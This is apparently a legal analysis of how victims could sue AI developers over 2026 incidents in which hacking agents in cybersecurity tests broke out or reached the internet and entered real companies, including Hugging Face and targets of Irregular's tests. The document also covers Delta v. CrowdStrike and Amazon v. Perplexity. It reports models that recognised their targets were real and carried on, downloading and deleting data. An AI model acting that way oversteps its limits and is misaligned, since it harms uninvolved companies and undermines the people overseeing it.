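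Even if Hugging Face got past this bar, section 1030(g) requires a violation of the CFAA, so the company would have to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, although only on the balance of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues think that victims could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but their civil theory, like their criminal one, leaves out the intent that the statute requires. The federal claim would probably fail unless OpenAI's internal messages showed that someone there expected the agents to break into another company.

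### California's hacking law

The CDAFA has a more generous damages rule. It allows the owner or lessee of a computer system or data to sue for "damage or loss" without any minimum amount (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). Covering lessees matters because many technology companies rent their servers.

Compensation under the CDAFA must include any reasonable and necessary expense of verifying that a system or its data "was or was not altered, damaged, or deleted". Hugging Face could therefore recover the cost of checking its public models and datasets, even though it found no tampering. California's model jury instructions cover money spent investigating the defendant's conduct as well as verifying it. OpenAI might object that salaries are not an "expenditure" caused by the break-in. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Middleton* would be a good answer, although a court interpreting California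 law wouldn't have to follow it.

Under the California statute, the court may also order the defendant to pay the victim's legal fees. The CFAA has no such provision, and in American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. For a small company with modest losses, recovering legal fees may be the most valuable part of the statute. The deadline to sue is also longer than the CFAA's, at three years from the act or the discovery of the damage, whichever is later.

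Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, are possible but unlikely. Hugging Face would need to prove a wilful violation, and then show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI acted with oppression, fraud or malice. California law also generally requires that a senior person in the company took part in or approved the misconduct.

The location of Hugging Face's servers would not matter much, because under the CDAFA a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another counts as having personally accessed it in both. The statute also prohibits knowingly causing a computer "to be accessed" without permission. That wording fits a company whose agents did the accessing better than the CFAA's "intentionally accesses" does.

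Hugging Face would have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the CDAFA requires. OpenAI knew that it was running agents that hack, but there is no public evidence that anyone there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face before the investigation of July 20. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI only needed to know that the agents were getting into outside computers of some kind. A nonprofit that was not itself a victim has already sued OpenAI under the CDAFA (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), so a California court may interpret the word before any victim sues.

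### Negligence and purely financial harm

A negligence claim would not require Hugging Face to prove intent. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), by a lawyer at Foley Hoag, argued that negligence may fit the break-in better than the CFAA. Zick thought that running the test without filters or adequate containment looked careless, particularly because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Zick wrote this in July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's later disclosures about the earlier escapes make it easier to argue that it failed to take reasonable care.

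AB 316 bars OpenAI from defending a California negligence claim by arguing that its agents acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable precautions or that nobody could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. It might also blame Hugging Face's own security, since one of the company's servers exposed passwords when it processed an uploaded dataset. California juries divide fault by percentage, so if a jury assigned 20 per cent to Hugging Face, the company's damages would fall by 20 per cent.

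The greatest obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which a plaintiff usually cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence. The California Supreme Court applied it in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground gas storage facility had driven thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses couldn't recover their lost income because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The court worried that the financial effects of an accident spread from one business to the next with no obvious stopping point.

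California recognises an exception if the plaintiff and the defendant have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow renovation had kept it from operating normally, even though the county that owned the building had hired the contractor. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, and delay was bound to hurt it. Hugging Face would have trouble using this exception because, although the agents chose it as a target, OpenAI never designed the test to affect the company.

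Hugging Face would do better to argue that the agents damaged its servers, some of which it had to rebuild, and that its loss was therefore not purely financial. Courts in insurance cases have disagreed about whether changes to software count as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers had suffered physical damage when a power failure wiped their programming, although the hardware still worked. In *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that had lost its database had lost nothing physical. These courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a negligence claim covers.

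If the servers count as damaged property, Hugging Face could recover the cost of repairing them and the income it lost while they were out of use. If they don't, it might recover nothing, however careless OpenAI was. That result would be rather odd, because an intruder who smashed a $500 hard drive would owe more in negligence than one who forced a company to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars finding out what had been copied.

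Proving gross negligence wouldn't by itself solve this. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a form releasing the city from liability. The California Supreme Court held that the form could not excuse gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so gross negligence could matter if a contract between them limits what one can claim from the other.

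### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property without taking it away. Courts began applying it to computers in the 1990s, and the leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over almost two years. Intel asked him to stop and tried to block the messages, without much success.

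The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi because his emails had not damaged Intel's computers or made them work less well. Intel had lost working time while employees read the messages and technicians tried to block them, but the court held that this was not an injury to the computers. The money a company spends to keep out unwanted messages does not count as such an injury either.

Hugging Face has a much stronger case for injury than Intel did, since the agents ran their own programs on its servers and left it with machines it could no longer trust. Because of the Intel ruling, however, a court might award the cost of rebuilding compromised servers but not the cost of checking servers that turned out to be untouched.

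The intruder must also have meant to use or touch the property, though it need not have meant any harm. Hamidi meant to send his emails to Intel, but Hugging Face would face the same question about OpenAI's intent as it would under the CFAA.

### A worked example

Suppose another developer's agents break into a company. Six of its engineers each spend 100 hours on the response at $120 an hour, which comes to $72,000. The company pays an outside forensics firm $250,000. It loses $40,000 in sales while its service is down, and another $300,000 over the following year as nervous customers cancel. A consultant estimates the harm to its reputation at $1 million.

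Assume also that the company can prove everything except the amount of compensation. The four claims would then treat its costs roughly as follows:

| Cost | CFAA | CDAFA | Negligence | Trespass to chattels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time, $72,000 | Yes | Yes | Only if the servers count as damaged property | Repair work only |
| Outside forensics, $250,000 | Yes | Yes | Only if the servers count as damaged property | Mostly no, unless needed for repairs |
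| Sales lost during the outage, $40,000 | Yes | Probably | Only if the servers count as damaged property | Probably |
| Later cancellations, $300,000 | Doubtful | Possibly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Harm to reputation, $1 million | Doubtful | Possibly, but hard to prove | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The CFAA claim is worth about $362,000. The CDAFA claim could reach $662,000 if the court accepts that the break-in caused the cancellations, and the company might also recover its legal fees. The consultant's $1 million figure for reputational harm is much less certain than it looks. Reputation matters to a business mostly because it brings in customers, so the figure probably includes the same cancellations, and a court would not award damages for them twice. It also would not award the cost of new security equipment that left the company better protected than before the break-in.

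The company still has to prove that the developer broke the law. If its lawyers put the chance of that at one in three, the CFAA claim is worth about $120,000 on average, before legal fees. A contested federal case with expert witnesses can easily cost more than that.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest case of a software maker being sued over mass disruption is Delta Air Lines' suit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which does not involve AI. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to its Falcon security software. The update crashed more than eight million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued that October in a Georgia state court. It did not specify a sum in its complaint, but has put the cost at more than $500 million. According to the Australian station 2LT, this consists of $550 million in lost revenue and extra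 expenses, less $50 million that Delta saved on fuel.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike proceed, including the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. News outlets disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the fraud and misrepresentation claims that the judge had dismissed.

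On gross negligence, the judge pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer, as Stempel reported for Reuters. Delta has not yet had to prove this. The ruling is still encouraging for victims of test break-ins, because it shows that skipping one simple precaution can support a claim of gross negligence. Hugging Face could make the same argument about OpenAI's decision in June not to stop the run after the alarm. OpenAI would reply that it found a problem and tried to fix it before going ahead, which CrowdStrike, by Delta's account, did not do.

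The computer trespass ruling is less useful to Hugging Face. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike made unauthorised changes to Delta's computers, but CrowdStrike undoubtedly meant to send the update to its customers, whereas OpenAI did not mean to send anything to Hugging Face.

Delta also had a contract with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap damages in whatever remains of the case at single-digit millions of dollars, around one per cent of what Delta says it lost. Gross negligence matters to Delta partly because proving it may let Delta avoid such a cap. A victim that has no contract with the developer faces no cap, but it also can't sue for breach of contract, which is the usual way to recover purely financial losses.

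In that respect, Hugging Face looks more like the passengers stranded by the outage, who had no contract with CrowdStrike and sued it for negligence and public nuisance. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case because a federal law, the Airline Deregulation Act, overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is a software company. Because the ruling depends on a law about airlines, it doesn't protect AI developers. It also leaves open whether people who have no contract with a careless software maker can recover financial losses from it.

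Neither case had produced a payout when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026. The company said Delta's case was still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and the passengers' appeal was pending. It had recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters over two financial years, after insurance. It had also offered settlements to some customers, which were too small to affect its accounts and covered entirely by its insurers.

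### Why Hugging Face has not sued

After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents had done, so that researchers could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

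On July 31 a CNN interviewer asked Delangue whether Hugging Face would sue if it did not get the computing power. "We don't want to," he replied. He said that AI needed more collaboration, and that a "tiny startup with like 200 people" had neither the legal resources nor the will to spend time on litigation. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took this as a hint that the company felt too small to sue a leading AI developer. But in the same interview Delangue called the attack a crime and said that companies whose mistakes lead to such attacks should be held accountable.

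Delangue also said he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI. Neither company appears to have announced a settlement since, although they could have reached one privately.

Hugging Face's decision makes sense even if it has a good case. Compensation depends on what the victim lost, and the cost of investigating and rebuilding after a few days of intrusion is unlikely to approach $100 million. A court also would not normally order a defendant to donate computing power to the plaintiff's users. Hugging Face can ask for both in a negotiation, where OpenAI also has to consider its reputation.

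Suing would also put a commercial relationship at risk. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and Delangue told CNN that it had been a good partner before the break-in. Many other victims will be in the same position or a weaker one, because their own products run on models from the company they would be suing. They may worry about their next contract even if the developer never threatens them.

Hugging Face has its own records of what the agents did on its servers, but its claims depend mostly on what OpenAI's staff knew and expected, and OpenAI holds the internal messages that could show this. A plaintiff can demand such messages in discovery, but usually only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. OpenAI has made surviving that motion easier than usual by publishing a detailed account of the earlier escapes. Delangue wanted every researcher to have the agents' records, and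 discovery might not achieve that, because courts often let companies keep such material confidential.

### Other victims and their insurers

No other victim of the July attack appears to have sued for damages. The Modal customer whose rented machine the agents took over might have a claim, as might the users whose tokens the agents found, but each probably lost little. La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026) described the nonprofit's September suit as the first known lawsuit over that summer's incidents, and noted that the group was not directly affected. The next major plaintiff was the state of California, which sued in November (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

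An insurer may yet sue for damages. An insurer that pays for a break-in can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused it, and it has less reason than its customer to stay friendly with the developer. This depends on the policy covering the loss. Zick warns that cyber insurance policies were written with human attackers in mind, and advises companies to check whether theirs exclude losses caused by AI.

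Insurers can also resist paying if the victim has already received money elsewhere. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court in Illinois that third parties have already fully compensated the airline for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If Hugging Face accepted a large contribution from OpenAI, its insurer might ask whether the money was a gift to the community or payment for the break-in.

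## The Anthropic, Meta and Google test break-ins: misconfiguration, contractors and unaware victims

Hugging Face detected its intruders and shut them out itself. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered in 2026 did not know until Anthropic told them. Meta and Google later disclosed similar test break-ins, and all three developers had been using the same outside testing firm, Irregular.

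The test machines were online by mistake, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything. There is no public evidence that anyone at the developers knew about the mistake. A victim's best claim would therefore be negligence, and much of the argument would be about whether the developer or the contractor should pay.

### What the companies disclosed

After OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during six of the runs. In each run the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a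 simulation without internet access, but had set no limits on where they could look. It also ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products.

On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Meta confirmed its own case on August 5 and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as Gold reported for CNN. An unnamed person cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI disclosed at about the same time that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test.

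Google was the last of the three AI companies to speak publicly about its break-ins, on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google said the intrusions caused no damage, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
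|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties | Carried on after failing to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a company with the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
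| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a vulnerability at one company | Not known |
| Google's Gemini | Guessed passwords at one company and used exposed credentials at two | Stopped, according to Google |

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular's own account, focuses on one test. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack and told them its name and its addresses inside the test network. The name happened to match a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the network, but in a handful of cases a model that could reach the internet attacked the real domain.

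Because several developers' models attacked that domain, adding up the companies' figures could count the same victim more than once. Irregular says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Each victim has its own legal claim however the incidents are counted. But the count could affect how much insurance is available, since many liability policies limit the payment per claim and treat related mistakes as a single claim.

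### Negligence or recklessness

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration. If so, its staff did not knowingly take a risk, and failing to discover the open connection was negligence at most. OpenAI's position is weaker because its staff had already seen agents get out. Cohen and colleagues apply their theory of recklessness to both companies, but it fits Anthropic poorly because Anthropic thought its models had no connection to outside networks.

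The evidence of negligence is strong, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Its July report lists precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". A plaintiff can generally use a company's statements against it. Courts don't let a plaintiff use repairs the defendant made afterwards to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But many courts don't apply this rule to the investigation that led to the repairs.

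Telling the models that they had no internet access may itself have been careless, because it gave them a reason to treat real computers as simulated ones. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The victim of that incident could argue that a better prompt would probably have prevented the break-in. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, so its victims would have a stronger argument if they focused on the open internet connection. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without it.

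The case for recklessness would be much stronger if someone had warned the staff, for example if an Irregular engineer had emailed a developer that a test was online. One of Sabin's sources said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests were typically connected to the internet. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Every developer also had a public warning from July 21, when OpenAI made its announcement. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review.

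The models' reasoning also contained warnings. In all four of Opus 4.7's runs, its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone monitoring the reasoning might have had time to intervene. But these warnings do not make the staff reckless if nobody read them. A plaintiff relying on them would first have to persuade a court to treat the model's knowledge as Anthropic's.

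In September, Anthropic described the models' behaviour as "recklessness". It also withdrew its July claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic was describing the models and not the people running them, so this isn't an admission of recklessness in the legal sense. But it also acknowledged that it had reported milder forms of the same behaviour before, which helps a victim show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that knows its models take harmful shortcuts has more reason to check the network connection.

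### Developer or contractor

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes the break-ins as more a problem of supplier management than of four developers losing control of their models. That is a fair description of the cause, but a victim can still sue the developer together with the contractor.

Irregular chose the fictional company's name and built the test environment. It says it normally checks whether a name is in use, that the real domain was not widely known, and that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward objected that these are different explanations and that Irregular had not said which one applied. In a negligence case, skipping the usual check would be good evidence of carelessness, but failing to predict that somebody would later register the name would not.

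Irregular also says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. If the developers set those deadlines, Irregular could argue that they share the blame for hurried checks.

Hiring a contractor does not excuse the developers' own conduct. Anthropic, for example, wrote the inaccurate prompt, supplied a model without its usual filters and did not review the transcripts closely enough to notice the break-ins.

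Making a developer pay for the contractor's mistakes is harder. A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, but there are exceptions for especially dangerous work and for certain duties that a company cannot delegate. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a car's owner liable for a crash caused by a mechanic's bad brake repair, even though the owner had not been careless. A victim could argue that a developer likewise cannot delegate the duty to contain a hacking model. However, the court relied on safety rules in California's vehicle code and on the risk of death or serious injury, and a stolen database is not obviously comparable.

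If both companies are at fault, California law lets the victim collect all of its financial losses from either one. Suppose a victim proves losses of $400,000, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the contractor and 40 per cent on the developer. The victim could collect the full $400,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover $240,000 from the contractor. If the contractor can't pay, the developer bears the shortfall. In some other states the developer would owe only its own share, $160,000.

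The two companies can agree on a different split, but that does not reduce what the victim can recover. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's liability to outsiders. With a broad indemnity, the developer in this example could pass the whole $400,000 on to the contractor, unless the contract also capped the contractor's liability, for example at the fee for the test. Irregular's contracts with the developers do not appear to be public.

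Such clauses work best when the parties have recorded who is responsible for what. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

### Victims who did not notice

A company that has not noticed a break-in has spent nothing on responding to it, so its recoverable loss may be close to zero. Once the developer tells the company what happened, the company has to pay for an investigation and, if the intruder copied personal data, may also have to notify the people affected. The disclosure therefore triggers most of the costs for which the company could sue the developer.

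The victim may struggle to establish what the model did because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out, the party that caused the harm holds the main record of it. An organisation whose systems a model entered in April might have overwritten its own logs by late July. Once a developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant transcripts, and a victim would be wise to demand in writing at once that it do so.

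Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.7 incident shows why victims need the underlying records. In July the company said the model had extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In September it said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deletion, unlike copying, is clearly damage under the CFAA, and it helps the victim avoid the economic loss rule. A victim that settled in August based on the public account might have settled for too little.

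Late notice matters less for the deadlines for civil claims. Suppose a model broke into an organisation's systems in April 2026 and the developer told the organisation on July 27. The CFAA's two years can run from the discovery of the damage, which would give the organisation until July 2028. But the statute says "damage", not "loss", so if the model only copied files, the developer might argue that the two years run from the break-in and end in April 2028. The CDAFA's three years would end in July 2029. The period for California negligence claims can also run from discovery, but it starts when the victim should have suspected wrongdoing, so a company that ignored its own security alerts in April could lose the extra months.

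Prosecutors have five years from the offence to bring charges, and late discovery does not extend that deadline. A break-in that stays secret for five years therefore usually cannot be prosecuted under federal hacking law.

American breach-notification laws don't solve the problem, because they mainly bind the organisation that held the data, not the intruder. Google learned of its incidents in late July. It contacted the affected companies but believed the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them publicly only when The Wall Street Journal reported them. The Record found that, as of August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators.

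### Whether liability discourages disclosure

OpenAI's announcement in 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27, and Irregular informed the affected developers before the end of the month. If OpenAI had said nothing, some of the victims might still not know about the break-ins. That is the best argument for leniency toward companies that come forward. Anthropic's search also produced much of the evidence that a plaintiff would use against the company, so a cautious lawyer might have advised a less thorough search.

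But leniency can also encourage carelessness. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes very little effort. A developer that can skip the check, apologise afterwards and pay nothing has less reason to do it next time, and the victims have to cover their own losses. The absence of lawsuits doesn't guarantee openness either. No victim is known to have sued over the Irregular tests, yet Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's report. Irregular said it had timed its own August report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented.

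A developer can save money by staying silent about a break-in that the victim is unlikely to notice. Suppose that disclosing it would cost the developer $1 million in compensation, legal fees and lost business, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of it coming out anyway. A developer that cared only about money would disclose only if getting caught would cost it more than $10 million. If the chance of discovery were 2 per cent, the threshold would be $50 million. Halving the cost of disclosure would halve both thresholds.

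One solution is to reduce the punishment for companies that disclose promptly, but not the compensation they owe. In American aviation, for example, pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under Justice Department policy, companies can also avoid prosecution if they report their own crimes early, cooperate and fix the problem, but they are generally expected to compensate victims. A blog post would not qualify, because the company has to report to the department itself.

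A similar rule for test break-ins could spare a developer fines and punitive damages if it told the victims within days and gave them the relevant records. The developer would still pay for the investigation and repairs. Anthropic might have qualified for its first three incidents, since it contacted the organisations three days after identifying the break-ins. Google would have qualified only if it had contacted the three organisations in its case soon after Irregular's warning in late July.

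## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is accessing the computer when an agent acts for a user

In the test break-ins, the developers or their contractors had set the tasks. A public agent takes instructions from a customer, so a court may have to decide whether the customer or the developer is accessing somebody else's computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about shopping, the Ninth Circuit decided on August 4, 2026 that it was probably the customer. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

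The ruling makes it harder to hold a developer responsible under the hacking laws for a break-in its customer ordered. It is of little help to a developer whose agents broke into a computer with no customer involved.

### How Comet shops

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a pair of running shoes from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests each page from Amazon. If the user has logged in to Amazon, the Assistant can work inside the user's account.

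Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this once the Assistant was shopping there. Amazon also wanted the Assistant to identify itself. Browsers send websites a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active, which made it hard to block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had blocked the Assistant once.

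Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Both companies had a lot of money at stake. Amazon earns some of its revenue from advertising and product placement, as McCarthy's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) explains, and a shopper who uses an agent may never see either.

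### The trial court's order

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she thought the case was close. This temporary order, meant to prevent harm until the court decides the case, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

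Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent far more than the $5,000 that the CFAA requires, partly on employee time building tools to detect and block Comet. The injunction never took effect, because she delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal.

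### Why the appeals court disagreed

Perplexity's main argument on appeal was that none of its computers had ever connected to Amazon's. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Comet's Assistant, unlike Safari, decides what to do next on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's.

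Judge Eric Tung said at the June hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Stockopedia reported. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

The three judges nevertheless ruled unanimously for Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and found that the Assistant is neither because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren* that accessing a computer means entering it or part of it, so Smith then had to decide who had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. He concluded that the customer had. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but on the evidence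 so far this did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Smith cited a definition from the federal firearms chapter to interpret "whoever", although the CFAA has its own definition of "person". This probably made no difference, since both definitions include companies and neither mentions software.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, because any interpretation that let Amazon win damages would apply in criminal cases too. If Perplexity was committing a crime by accessing Amazon's computers, then customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose those customers to criminal liability.

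The weakest part of the opinion is its treatment of the instructions. The customer chooses the shoes, but Perplexity's servers work out how to get them. Smith gave the customer's choice much more weight than the servers' decisions, without really explaining why. The problem is more serious under California's CDAFA, which also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. A natural reading of "causes" includes sending a browser step-by-step instructions. Smith held that the CDAFA claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, but California courts can interpret the statute differently.

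### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence it had presented, so Amazon could still win at trial. Smith left open whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself enters the computer. He also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as negligence.

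Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Perplexity's account of how its servers work was central to the ruling, so proving it wrong in an important respect would make Amazon's case much stronger.

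Amazon is now relying more on contract law. That September it also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service. But contract law is little help to the typical hacking victim, who has no agreement with the intruder.

### What "without authorization" means

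Because the court found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, it never decided whether Perplexity had authorization. That question will return if Amazon produces better evidence of access. Three earlier cases would then matter most:

- ***Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016).** Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it sent their Facebook friends messages promoting Power. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had no authorization after the letter, whatever its users wanted.
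- ***Van Buren v. United States* (2021).** A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and had only used it for a bad reason. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down.
- ***hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022).** hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably did not apply, because anyone could see the profiles without a password.

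These rulings are reasonably consistent. A website owner can't make reading a public page a federal crime by objecting to it. The owner's objection does count when the page is behind a password, and under *Power Ventures* it overrides the account holder's permission. *Van Buren* protects people who have their own right to access a computer but break a rule about what they may do there. Perplexity could argue that Amazon's ban on agents is only a rule about how customers may use their accounts. Amazon would answer that the police sergeant in *Van Buren* had his own login, whereas Perplexity was using other people's.

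It is less clear whether an Amazon login is the kind of gate these courts meant. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Orin Kerr pointed out that many websites use accounts mainly to keep track of customers. The passwords in *Power Ventures*, by contrast, protected private messages. An Amazon account does both, since it helps Amazon personalise recommendations but also holds addresses, payment details and past orders. A court might therefore treat an agent that searches for shoes differently from one that opens the order history.

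The law is also somewhat unsettled on whether a cease-and-desist letter can make access to a computer unauthorized. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can do this or whether contracts and policies can too. Until it decides, federal trial courts in California must follow *Power Ventures*, which held that a letter can.

### Should the user's permission be enough?

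Kerr thinks someone who borrows a password should have the same rights as its owner, but only while acting for the owner. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account so she could collect his students' assignments. For legal purposes, he wrote, "she was me". By contrast, a man named Rich paid a customer's employee for a password to the lending site LendingTree and used it for his own profit. Kerr equates that with using a stolen password.

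On this view, Perplexity has permission while the Assistant buys the shoes the customer asked for. It would lose that permission if it used the same login to collect Amazon's prices for a product of its own. Permission can also end partway through a job. Kerr cites a case in which an employee who had a key to his boss's house to feed the pets committed a trespass when he used it to go in for another reason.

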